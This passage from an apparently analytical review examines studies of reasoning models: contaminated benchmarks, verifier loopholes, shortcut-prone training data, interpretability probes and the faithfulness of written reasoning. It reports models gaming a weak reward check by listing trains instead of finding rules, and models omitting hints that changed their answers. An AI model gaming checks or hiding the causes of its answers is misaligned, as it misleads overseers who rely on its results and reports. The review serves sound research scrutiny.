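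The original model solved 78% of the "leaked" MATH-500 questions, although these were supposed to be questions it got wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this to stored answers that the model could already retrieve. But some of these questions may have been mislabeled. A model will sometimes fail a question it usually solves, and their rule would count a question as leaked if the model failed it once and then solved it, even if the question had never been in the training data.

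Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, partly because the leaked questions became easier to complete after training. But when Wu and colleagues gave the original model the first 60% of each of the 272 questions, it completed only one. If Qwen had not stored these questions, layers 18 to 20 may be doing something besides retrieving answers, such as determining the style of the solution.

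#### Turning the effect up and down

Yan and colleagues also picked ten neurons in each layer and multiplied their activity by a constant while the model was running. At layer 18, weakening the neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. On LiveMathBench, the changes in accuracy followed no pattern.

The effect is small, and the choice of neurons makes it hard to interpret. Each neuron's score depended partly on whether it favoured the tokens of the correct answer. Strengthening such neurons could raise accuracy even in a model with no stored answers, although LiveMathBench should then have improved too. In the appendix's results for every layer, accuracy also swings by about 15 points at layers 20 and 22, with no clear order. The accuracies there are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests a sample of only 40 questions.

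One of their examples is more persuasive than the averages. The question asks for an infinite sum of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers, and the answer is 2. With the neurons strengthened threefold, the model wrote a program, made up the program's output, and listed partial sums that rose steadily to 2.519. It then concluded that the sums approach 2. A correct answer that contradicts the working is what one would expect from a model that had stored the answer.

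In another example, by contrast, a slip in the working explains the model's answer without any reference to memory. The model had to solve −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8 and add the two ends of the resulting range, which gives 4. In one run it answered 3, which Yan and colleagues attribute to a weak retrieval signal at layer 19. But the written working shows that the model added 1 to the lower end and forgot to add it to the upper one, so it summed −1 and 4.

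In their last and most practically useful test, a probe at layer 19 classified whether each question looked like a leaked one, and the program weakened 50 neurons only when the probe flagged the question. Among 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had begun to solve after the false training, the probe flagged 79, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The probe flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. At least 19 of the new successes therefore seem to have depended on this route. The model still solved the other 109, so ordinary explanations such as the template remain possible for those.

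#### How far the result extends

The controls mostly support the idea that the mechanism depends on contamination. In Llama and OLMo, copying activations recovered very little accuracy at any layer. On LiveMathBench, scores rose slightly, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to better formatting. Resetting layers made no difference on those questions, but it did affect the LiveMathBench questions that the model had always solved, so these layers may also contribute to ordinary problem solving.

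Results within the Qwen family are mixed. In a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. The newer Qwen3-8B also completed truncated questions from memory, but copying its activations gave results like those for Llama and OLMo.

The study mainly explains what false rewards do to a model that has already memorized the test. It doesn't show that training with correct rewards works the same way. On Wu and colleagues' clean arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped, so ordinary training must do more than help the model retrieve answers.

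### Loopholes in the reward check

A reward check can also teach a shortcut that doesn't involve stored answers, if a crude output can pass it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which some trains go east and others go west. The model sees each train's cars and has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car."

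A simple check applies the model's rule to the listed trains and accepts it if it classifies every train correctly. A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on). Helff and colleagues therefore also ran every answer through a stricter check, which uses the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still passes after the renaming, unlike a list of names. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the simple check and failed the strict one.

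The table gives the number of shortcuts at each level of difficulty, out of 250 puzzles per level. The last column is the percentage of the hardest puzzles that the model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
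| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and common on hard ones, which suggests that the models used them when they couldn't find a rule. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts but also solved many more hard puzzles properly.

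Helff and colleagues say that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since the other models produced none, but their table supports a weaker claim. GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, GPT-5 produced four in a thousand puzzles, and OLMo 3 32B, which was also trained with RLVR, produced none. OpenAI does not publish its training methods in detail, so we can only presume that its models were trained this way. The comparison between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 is cleaner, because the newer model had the same kind of reward training for longer, but it rests on 13 shortcuts.

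Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of OLMo 3 7B on the train puzzles in the same way, except that one earned rewards from the simple check and the other from the strict one. For about 250 steps, the first copy's answers scored equally well on both checks. After that, its score on the simple check kept rising while its score on the strict one levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The copy trained with the strict check showed almost no gap at any stage.

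This comparison establishes the cause for one small model on one kind of puzzle, because the copies differed only in the check. It also fits the earlier finding that training reinforces what a model already does occasionally. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to find a loophole by chance can't learn to exploit it, and that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning such exploits in a setting where Qwen models of a similar size learned them.

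### Training questions with an easy way out

Training can teach a shortcut even when the answer check is perfect, if the questions allow one. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A typical question describes people moving an object while others are out of the room, then asks where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks the object is.

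A strong language model searched eight popular datasets for simple rules that would answer their questions, and found such rules in four. In one of these, Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left. This rule answers 95% of the questions correctly, and 99% of the most deeply nested ones, without using anyone else's beliefs.

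Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, another of the four flawed datasets, by rewarding correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on that dataset but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, had nearly the same effect (95.8% on ExploreToM and 34.2% on Hi-ToM). The data was therefore more at fault than the training method.

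When they trained on OpenToM, in which their search had found no easy rule, reward training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 89.1%, and this time some of the gain carried over to other datasets. On ExploreToM, accuracy went up by nine points, from 62.0% to 71.0%, and on ToMATO by about three, from 67.5% to 70.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions did worse on both, and it lowered accuracy on ToMATO by more than ten percentage points.

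Zhong and colleagues also ran altered-condition tests like those used in mathematics, making small changes that reverse the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike" in a story. On OpenToM, the reward-trained model's score fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the fine-tuned model's from 83.1% to 66.0%. They attribute most of the reward-trained model's remaining errors to changes that left the right answer unclear.

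Their comparison between flawed and clean data is less controlled than the one between the two reward checks. ExploreToM and OpenToM differ in many ways besides the easy rule, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove there isn't one. The transfer tests also differ, since the model trained on flawed data was tested on Hi-ToM, which has a strong shortcut of its own, while the one trained on clean data was tested on ToMATO and ExploreToM. The reversed stories are better evidence because they test the model on the material it learned from. On these stories, after reward training on clean questions, the model mostly changed its answers when the facts changed.

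## What the internal activity of trained models encodes

Even if a model's answers change when the facts do, as in the reversed stories of Zhong and colleagues, they can't show how the model reached them, because two solvers can give the same answers on every test by different methods. On the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a solver that applies the odd/even rule would give the same answers up to seven disks as one that recites stored lists of moves for those sizes.

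The two solvers should differ internally. The first has to compute whether the number of disks is odd before it moves. If an experimenter reversed that internal value, the solver should make a full set of legal moves but finish on the wrong peg. The same change should not have this effect in the second solver, which only has to select a memorized list of moves.

### Reading a value and changing it

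The simplest way to test whether a model's activations encode a property, such as whether the number of disks is odd or even, is to train a probe on activations from many inputs labelled with that property. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs, the property can be read from the activations.

A probe finds only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations themselves and splits them into features, few of them active at once. If *x* is the list of activations at one point in the network, the autoencoder computes

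*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), and rebuilds *x* as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each entry of *f* is the strength of one feature, each column of *D* is that feature's direction, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training makes *x̂* close to *x* while penalising the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, split 4,096 activations into 65,536 features this way. About 85 features were active at a time, and together they captured 84% of the variation. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest, so the name is an interpretation.

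Neither tool shows that the model uses the information, since some of the information in its activations never affects its output. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which Yan and colleagues used to locate the effect of false rewards. Another is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text.

A model may make no use of information that researchers can read from its internal activity. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied small models built on GPT-2 that replace written steps with a few internal vectors, known as latent thoughts. Earlier researchers had interpreted these vectors as a search through a graph, in which the model holds several candidate paths and gradually narrows them down to the right one. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control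 model that could not feed one thought into the next, although the search was supposed to depend on that ability.

Removing the thoughts lowered one model's accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it didn't need the vectors that seemed to show a search. On school arithmetic, the same kind of model fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Removal alone can't prove that a model ignored the thoughts when they were present, because it may have another way to reach the answer without them. But patching the thoughts also had no effect on the graph task.

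### Inside models that learned tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 reachable positions, and a program can work out the best move in each. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding a legal move, the correct format and the best move equally. They saved a copy of each model every 300 steps and examined its internal activity.

The table gives the percentage of best moves for each model. The untrained versions had to answer in the same format, so the gain does not come from learning the format.

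| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, new symbols for X and O | Trained, board drawn as a grid of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4 | 42.1 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.0 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 22.6 |

The best model lost about a third of its accuracy when the prompt showed the board as a drawing instead of describing it in words. A solver that understood the position well should not lose that much, although a small language model may have trouble reading the drawing.

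Memorizing positions does not explain the gains. In one version of the experiment, Nagar and Tan kept whole families of positions out of training, so the model never saw a test position, even rotated or reflected. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the best move in 71.9% of the held-out positions and 72.9% of the positions it had trained on.

Nagar and Tan also checked whether the model made corresponding moves on boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. It did so in 56.7% of pairs from families it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs from new ones. On pairs where each board has a single best move, the figures were 60.0% and 62.7%. A solver that exploited symmetry would have scored 100%. They conclude that the model does not use symmetry.

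This is reasonable, but the description "barely half the time" makes the score sound closer to chance than it is. On boards with a single best move, the model was right about 62% of the time. If its answers on the two boards were independent, it would be right on both only about 39% of the time. Its answers to related boards therefore tend to be right or wrong together, perhaps because some positions are easy in any orientation. Symmetry is also a poor test of whether a model has a general procedure, because a program that searches every continuation plays perfectly without using symmetry.

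### What training changed, and what it left alone

To study the models' internal activity, Nagar and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary web text, because features learned from a narrow set of texts can reflect those texts more than the model. They ran the tic-tac-toe positions through the autoencoders and plotted the result with t-SNE, a method for mapping high-dimensional data in two dimensions. They then measured how well each property of a position separated the points along the map's main axis, using *F*, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

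The table shows *F* at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the scores of probes trained directly on the model's middle-layer activations. Probe scores are the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Property | *F* before training | *F* after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game progression (early, middle or late) | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
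| Strategic situation (such as "must block") | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry family | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Measured by *F*, game progression came to dominate the internal activity, while strategy and symmetry stayed weak. Nagar and Tan infer that training taught the models to rely more on information explicit in the prompt rather than to develop higher-level ideas about the game.

The finding that game progression became more prominent with training depends on the t-SNE map. Such maps keep neighbouring points together, but their axes have no fixed meaning. In an appendix, Nagar and Tan repeat the comparison without t-SNE, using the direction in which the raw activations vary most. The share of that variation due to whose turn it is fell from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share due to game progression, already larger before training, stayed near 0.20. They say this reproduces the direction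 of the change, but it reproduces only the fall in turn and not the rise in game progression.

The probe scores, which are more dependable because they involve no autoencoder and no map, barely change with training. Nagar and Tan summarize their results as showing that training neither adds nor removes information about these concepts. The strategic information was limited from the start. Its probe score was well above chance, but a more flexible probe raised it only to about 0.75.

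This leaves unexplained why accuracy in play rose from 8% to 76%, since nothing on the list became easier to read from the activations. One possible reason is that Nagar and Tan recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any working. If a model detects a threat only while it is writing, those activations would show no sign of it. They acknowledge this, but it is a serious gap in a study of reward training for reasoning, because such training mostly changes the written working.

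Relying on game progression and turn would not in itself be a shortcut, because every sound player needs to know whose turn it is. To show a shortcut, an experiment would have to find that the model chooses moves by how full the board is when it should be responding to threats.

#### Where the move is decided

Nagar and Tan's patching experiment addresses this question more directly. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one opposing piece but had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without patching. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's best move in only 12 cases.

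The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Steering the middle layers along the direction that encodes whose turn it is never made the model switch to the other player's moves. So the reorganisation that *F* detects in the middle layers does not by itself decide the move, though those layers might still contribute through text positions that the patch did not change. A change that takes effect only three layers before the output is better evidence of where the model holds its choice than of how it made the choice.

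The models are also far smaller than the reasoning models in the Apple study, and each answer is one move in a solved game. Training did make Qwen2.5-1.5B much better at full games. The trained version forfeited none of 154 games, while the untrained version forfeited 121 of 160. The study is good evidence that a small model can improve greatly without its processing of the prompt becoming any more strategic, but weak evidence that the improvement consists of exploiting patterns.

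### Backtracking in larger models

Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another, usually after a word such as "Wait". Several teams have looked for the source of this behavior in open models with 8 billion or more parameters. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that adding or subtracting certain directions in the activations of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed how often the models backtracked and how much uncertainty they expressed.

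Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the base model already has such a direction. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version on the same written solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical.

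Steering with the base model's direction reliably made the distilled model backtrack more, but neither direction had this effect on the base model. The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that training connected it to this new behaviour.

The researchers measured backtracking by the share of the words "wait" and "hmm", so the experiment shows that steering makes the model hesitate more often, but not that it hesitates when something is wrong. The steering direction was also active in much of the text and was a poor indicator of where backtracking occurred. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals, and they tested only one pair of models.

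### Running a base model with a reasoning model's timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the same idea by measuring accuracy. They trained small sparse autoencoders, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they used, on whole sentences from a reasoning model's chain of thought. Each feature represented a type of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a direction that makes the base model produce that kind of step.

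Then they ran both models together, with the base model generating the text. When the two differed on the next token, the reasoning model's most active feature determined which direction to add to the base model's activations. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for some of the nine pairs. The last column is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closed.

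| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model, steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | reward | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | reward | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | reward | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | distillation-style, then reward | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

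Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four reward-trained models. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Models with similar final scores had therefore changed in different ways internally, which comparing their answers would not have shown. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

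The controls support the first part. In the reward-trained pairs tested, steering affected only 5–12% of tokens, and choosing the step type at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%. Steering the base model in random directions made it perform worse than not steering it. A handful of directions also can't store the answers to hundreds of problems.

But the steered model depends on the reasoning model, which reads every token, determines when to intervene and selects the type of step. The result shows that the base model can carry out the steps when something else selects them. Half or nearly half of the gap on the harder problems also remains for the 7B and 32B models, so timing does not explain the whole difference. The conclusion about distillation is less secure, because Venhoff and colleagues concede that their method may have failed to find suitable directions.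 All the reward-trained models also came from one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, built on Qwen2.5.

The finding of Venhoff and colleagues agrees with the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, in which base models could solve most of the problems that their trained versions solved. It does not show that the trained models rely on shortcuts. Venhoff and colleagues say that reward training teaches "heuristics", but they use the word for any learned rule about when to take a certain kind of step. Their experiment can't distinguish a sound rule, such as checking a result whenever two methods disagree, from a crude one, such as writing "wait" every few sentences.

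### Features that appear only after training

Galichin and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about base models. They listed ten words typical of a reasoning model's chain of thought, including words of doubt and reconsideration, and looked for features that were active around them in the R1-distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. From 200 candidates, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

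To find out when these features arose, Galichin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model and then continued its training on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. None of the 46 features appeared in the base model with ordinary text, and 4% appeared with reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51–60% appeared. They conclude that the features exist only after reasoning training.

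The 0% figure for the base model means little, because the method also found none of the features in the reasoning model on ordinary text. The comparison on reasoning text is more informative, but the method missed at least 40% of the features even at the final stage, so a feature it doesn't find may still be present. The method counted a feature as present only if a direction in the new autoencoder closely matched it, and an autoencoder can leave out a direction that the activations contain.

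The conflict with Ward and colleagues, who found a usable direction in the same base model, may therefore come mostly from differences in method. All three teams studied the distilled Llama model, and their results are compatible if the base model has some of the components but distillation builds the features that use them. Evidence from Venhoff and colleagues suggests that reward training builds fewer new features than distillation does.

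Galichin and colleagues also strengthened individual features while the model solved problems. The best feature raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, and another raised its score on MATH-500 from 93.2% to 95.4%. The AIME gain is four problems out of 30 and the best result among ten features, so chance could easily produce it. The MATH-500 gain is partly a result of selection, because they chose nine of the ten features by their scores on that benchmark. Strengthening features also lengthened the model's working by up to 20.5% on MATH-500, which is harder to attribute to chance and is what one would expect from features that promote second thoughts.

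### Features for "wait"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that features like these may respond to words rather than to reasoning. Their mathematical argument assumes that the activity has two parts, a fixed cue that accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", with strength *a*, and the reasoning itself, with strength *b*. The reasoning part varies in *m* different directions because people can phrase and arrange the same argument in many ways.

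The penalty that keeps features sparse, λ, subtracts a fixed amount from the cue. It removes nearly all of the varied part, because each of its many small components falls below the threshold. Even with a perfect set of directions, the share of that part's energy that survives is on average at most

√(2/π) · e<sup>−*u*²/2</sup> / *u*, where *u* = λ√*m* / (2*b*)

If λ equals *b*, at most about 5% survives when the reasoning varies in 16 directions, and less than 0.01% when it varies in 64. Ma and colleagues present this idealised model as motivation for their tests, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

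One study tested the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

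This seriously weakens claims that a single feature represents reflection, especially when researchers found the feature by searching near words like "wait". But the standard is strict, since a feature for hesitation could reasonably respond to an inserted "wait". Failing to find a single feature for reasoning also doesn't mean that the model doesn't reason, because Ma and colleagues' argument implies that sparse autoencoders would tend to miss reasoning spread over many directions. Venhoff and colleagues' steering result is less exposed to this criticism because it rests on changes in accuracy and comparisons with random directions.

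### Activity on unfamiliar problems

Many of the critics' explanations of shortcuts are guesses about what a model saw in training, so an internal sign that a question is unfamiliar to a model would help with the dispute. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible sign. It measures how concentrated the activation in a model's final layer is at the end of a question, using the share of total squared activation in the largest 10% of values. If a layer had ten values, nine of them 1 and one of them 3, that share would be 9/18, or 50%. If all ten were equal, it would be 10%.

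The share rose as problems got harder, whether in higher-level competition problems, multiple-choice questions with more wrong options, contexts that contradicted what the model had learned, or longer texts. Jin and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on an invented set of facts and rules. Its activity on the material it mastered first became more concentrated and then spread out again, which suggests that familiarity makes activity more spread out.

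The signal responds to unfamiliar problems, but also to long ones and ones with many options, so it can't yet be used to distinguish them. It appears in averages over many questions but is noisy for single ones. Jin and colleagues used ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama models that answered without written steps, and found the pattern less stable when models wrote out their steps. Whether the pattern holds in reasoning models is an open question.

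None of these experiments examined a reasoning model's internal activity while it worked on the Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing. DeepSeek-R1 would be a natural subject, because its weights are public and Shojaee and colleagues have already run it on their own servers. A probe could decode the position of each disk from R1's activity as it writes out the eight-disk solution. If the decoded positions stayed correct up to the first wrong move, and altering the encoded positions changed the next move to one that suited them, R1 would be tracking the puzzle and making occasional errors. If altering them made no difference, its moves would more likely come from a remembered sequence.

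## Whether the written steps produce the answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, the written moves are the answer, so a model has to write them however it finds them. Most problems ask only for a number or a letter, which a model could reach by a quick internal route while writing steps that play no part in it. A reader could not tell this from the text. Critics and defenders of reasoning models both treat the quality of the written steps as evidence of the quality of the reasoning, but it is weak evidence if the steps do not affect the answer.

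### Editing one step

Jia and Mu tested whether the written steps produce the answer by inserting errors into solutions that a model had got right. In one of their examples, a model has written that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. They change the purchase to 7 and the total to 12, delete the rest, and let the model continue. It can follow the error and answer 12, explicitly correct the 7 to 3, or answer 8 without mentioning the error.

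The edits on GSM8K changed numbers and arithmetic signs. On MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of harder reasoning tasks), the edits inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Test | Solved before editing | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it |
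|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
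| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests and not specifically to write long reasoning. Both followed the planted error more often on the tests that were harder for them, and Llama, the less accurate of the two, followed it more often than Gemma on every test. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written steps as a task approaches the limit of what the model can do.

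Only GSM8K had edited numbers, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the other tests. Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements misled it on only 6.5% of GSM8K continuations, so the low rate there does not come from the kind of edit. The kind of edit did matter on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, where edited numbers misled Gemma 64.5% of the time and false statements only 18.6%.

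In the study's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit accounts for 0.8%. These shares are hard to trust because the level treated as most difficult contained only arithmetic problems with edited numbers. Comparisons within MMLU are better evidence because the format and the edits stayed the same. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where it is 93% accurate, and in over half of cases in college mathematics, where it is 36% accurate.

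#### Who decides what counts as a correction

A program can check whether the final answer is wrong, but deciding whether a model that got the right answer corrected the error or ignored it requires judgement. Jia and Mu sorted the clearer cases with a keyword rule and gave the 3,952 ambiguous ones to another language model, Claude Haiku. To test how much the judge's instructions mattered, they had all 15,336 continuations that did not follow the error judged again under four versions of the instructions. The share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four versions.

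In one borderline case, the planted step claimed that "not true" evaluates to true, and the model carried on with the correct value without mentioning the claim. Under the main version of the instructions, this was a correction because the model had used the right value, but two human annotators counted it as ignoring the error. The annotators read 500 continuations, agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, and moved 86 of the 119 cases that the study had labelled as corrections into the "ignored" group. The "ignored" and "corrected" columns are therefore best added together.

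The "followed" column is more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard. The annotators checked a sample of 35 supposed failures on that test and found that 40% had reached the right answer, which the scoring program had missed. In a small random sample, they found that Gemma followed errors on BIG-Bench Hard 24% of the time, compared with 44% according to the study's labels. The rates in that sample were 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the tests rank in the same order, but the gap between them is probably narrower than the table suggests.

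#### The distilled model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed planted errors much less often than the other two, even on problems it usually fails. Jia and Mu attribute this to a checking habit acquired through reinforcement learning. But this model learned by distillation from R1's written solutions, so the result is only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

Another problem is that Jia and Mu altered steps in the solution that the model writes after its thinking tokens. By then the model had presumably already worked through the problem, and could use that earlier work to repair a damaged line. Editing the thinking tokens would be a more direct test. The model also solved only 38.5% of GSM8K, against a published figure of about 85%. Jia and Mu attribute the gap to always choosing the model's most probable token. Their test keeps only questions that the model first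 solved, so the 1,603 continuations come from an unusual selection of questions.

#### Steering

Jia and Mu also tried to control whether Gemma followed an error. They trained probes on its activations that predicted whether it would ignore the error with 79.4% accuracy, about 12 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. The margin fell to about 6 points when they measured accuracy against human labels.

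They then added a probe's direction to the activations while Gemma was writing. In 726 trials on cases where Gemma had ignored the error, this never made it follow the error. Cases where it had followed the error hardly changed either, and random directions had as much effect as the probe's. With eight directions at once and the strongest setting, they changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error. The probes can partly predict the behaviour, but what they detect does not seem to control it, or at least not in a form that adding a direction can change.

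### Why ignoring an error is not the same as taking a shortcut

A solver is reasoning well if it continues correctly after a damaged step, or if it worked out 5 + 3 internally before writing anything. A solver that memorized the answer 8 from its training data would also ignore the planted error, but it is the only one of the three that relies on a shortcut.

"Decorative" is also too strong a word for the steps on GSM8K. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Jia and Mu's models, on the same benchmark. It solved 84.6% of the problems when it wrote out steps and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. Llama still reached the right answer in about 88% of continuations in Jia and Mu's test, most likely because it could write further steps after the damaged one.

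The results change when the model cannot write further steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also damaged one step and deleted the rest, but then immediately measured the model's preference for the right answer. On GSM8K, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one shrank by more than 96% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. Some of that loss must come from the deleted steps rather than the error, so their measure probably overstates the effect of a single step, while Jia and Mu's understates the importance of the steps as a whole.

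Ye and colleagues also found a case where the steps seem not to matter. On logic problems with true-or-false answers, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was 99% accurate, and the margin by which it favored the right answer grew by about half when they damaged a step. It evidently had another way to reach the answer, but the experiment can't show whether it used valid logic or a cue in the wording.

Changing both the question and the step would distinguish a model that checks the step correctly from one that recalls a stored answer. The table gives the answer each kind would reach on the apple problem.

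| Question | Written step | Checks the question | Recalls a stored answer | Follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buys 3 | buys 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| buys 3 | buys 7 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| buys 7 | buys 3 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| buys 7 | buys 7 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

Jia and Mu ran the equivalent of the test in the second row, where checking and recall give the same answer. The test in the third row separates the two, but it would not catch a solver that adds up every number it sees. Some of the changes to the question should therefore alter the method needed to solve it, as the extra price and discount do in the phone-call problem from GSM-Symbolic. A model that ignored planted errors and still answered the altered questions correctly would have a sound procedure, whether or not it carried out that procedure in the written steps.

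Even then, as Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, such interventions show whether written steps affect answers in general, but do not settle whether a particular solution reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Hints that the model does not mention

Experimenters can also test whether the written steps reflect the cause of an answer by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and keep the cases where the model changes its answer to B. The hint presumably caused the change, so an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it.

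The best-known study of this kind is by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who put six types of hint into questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The models' written reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out.

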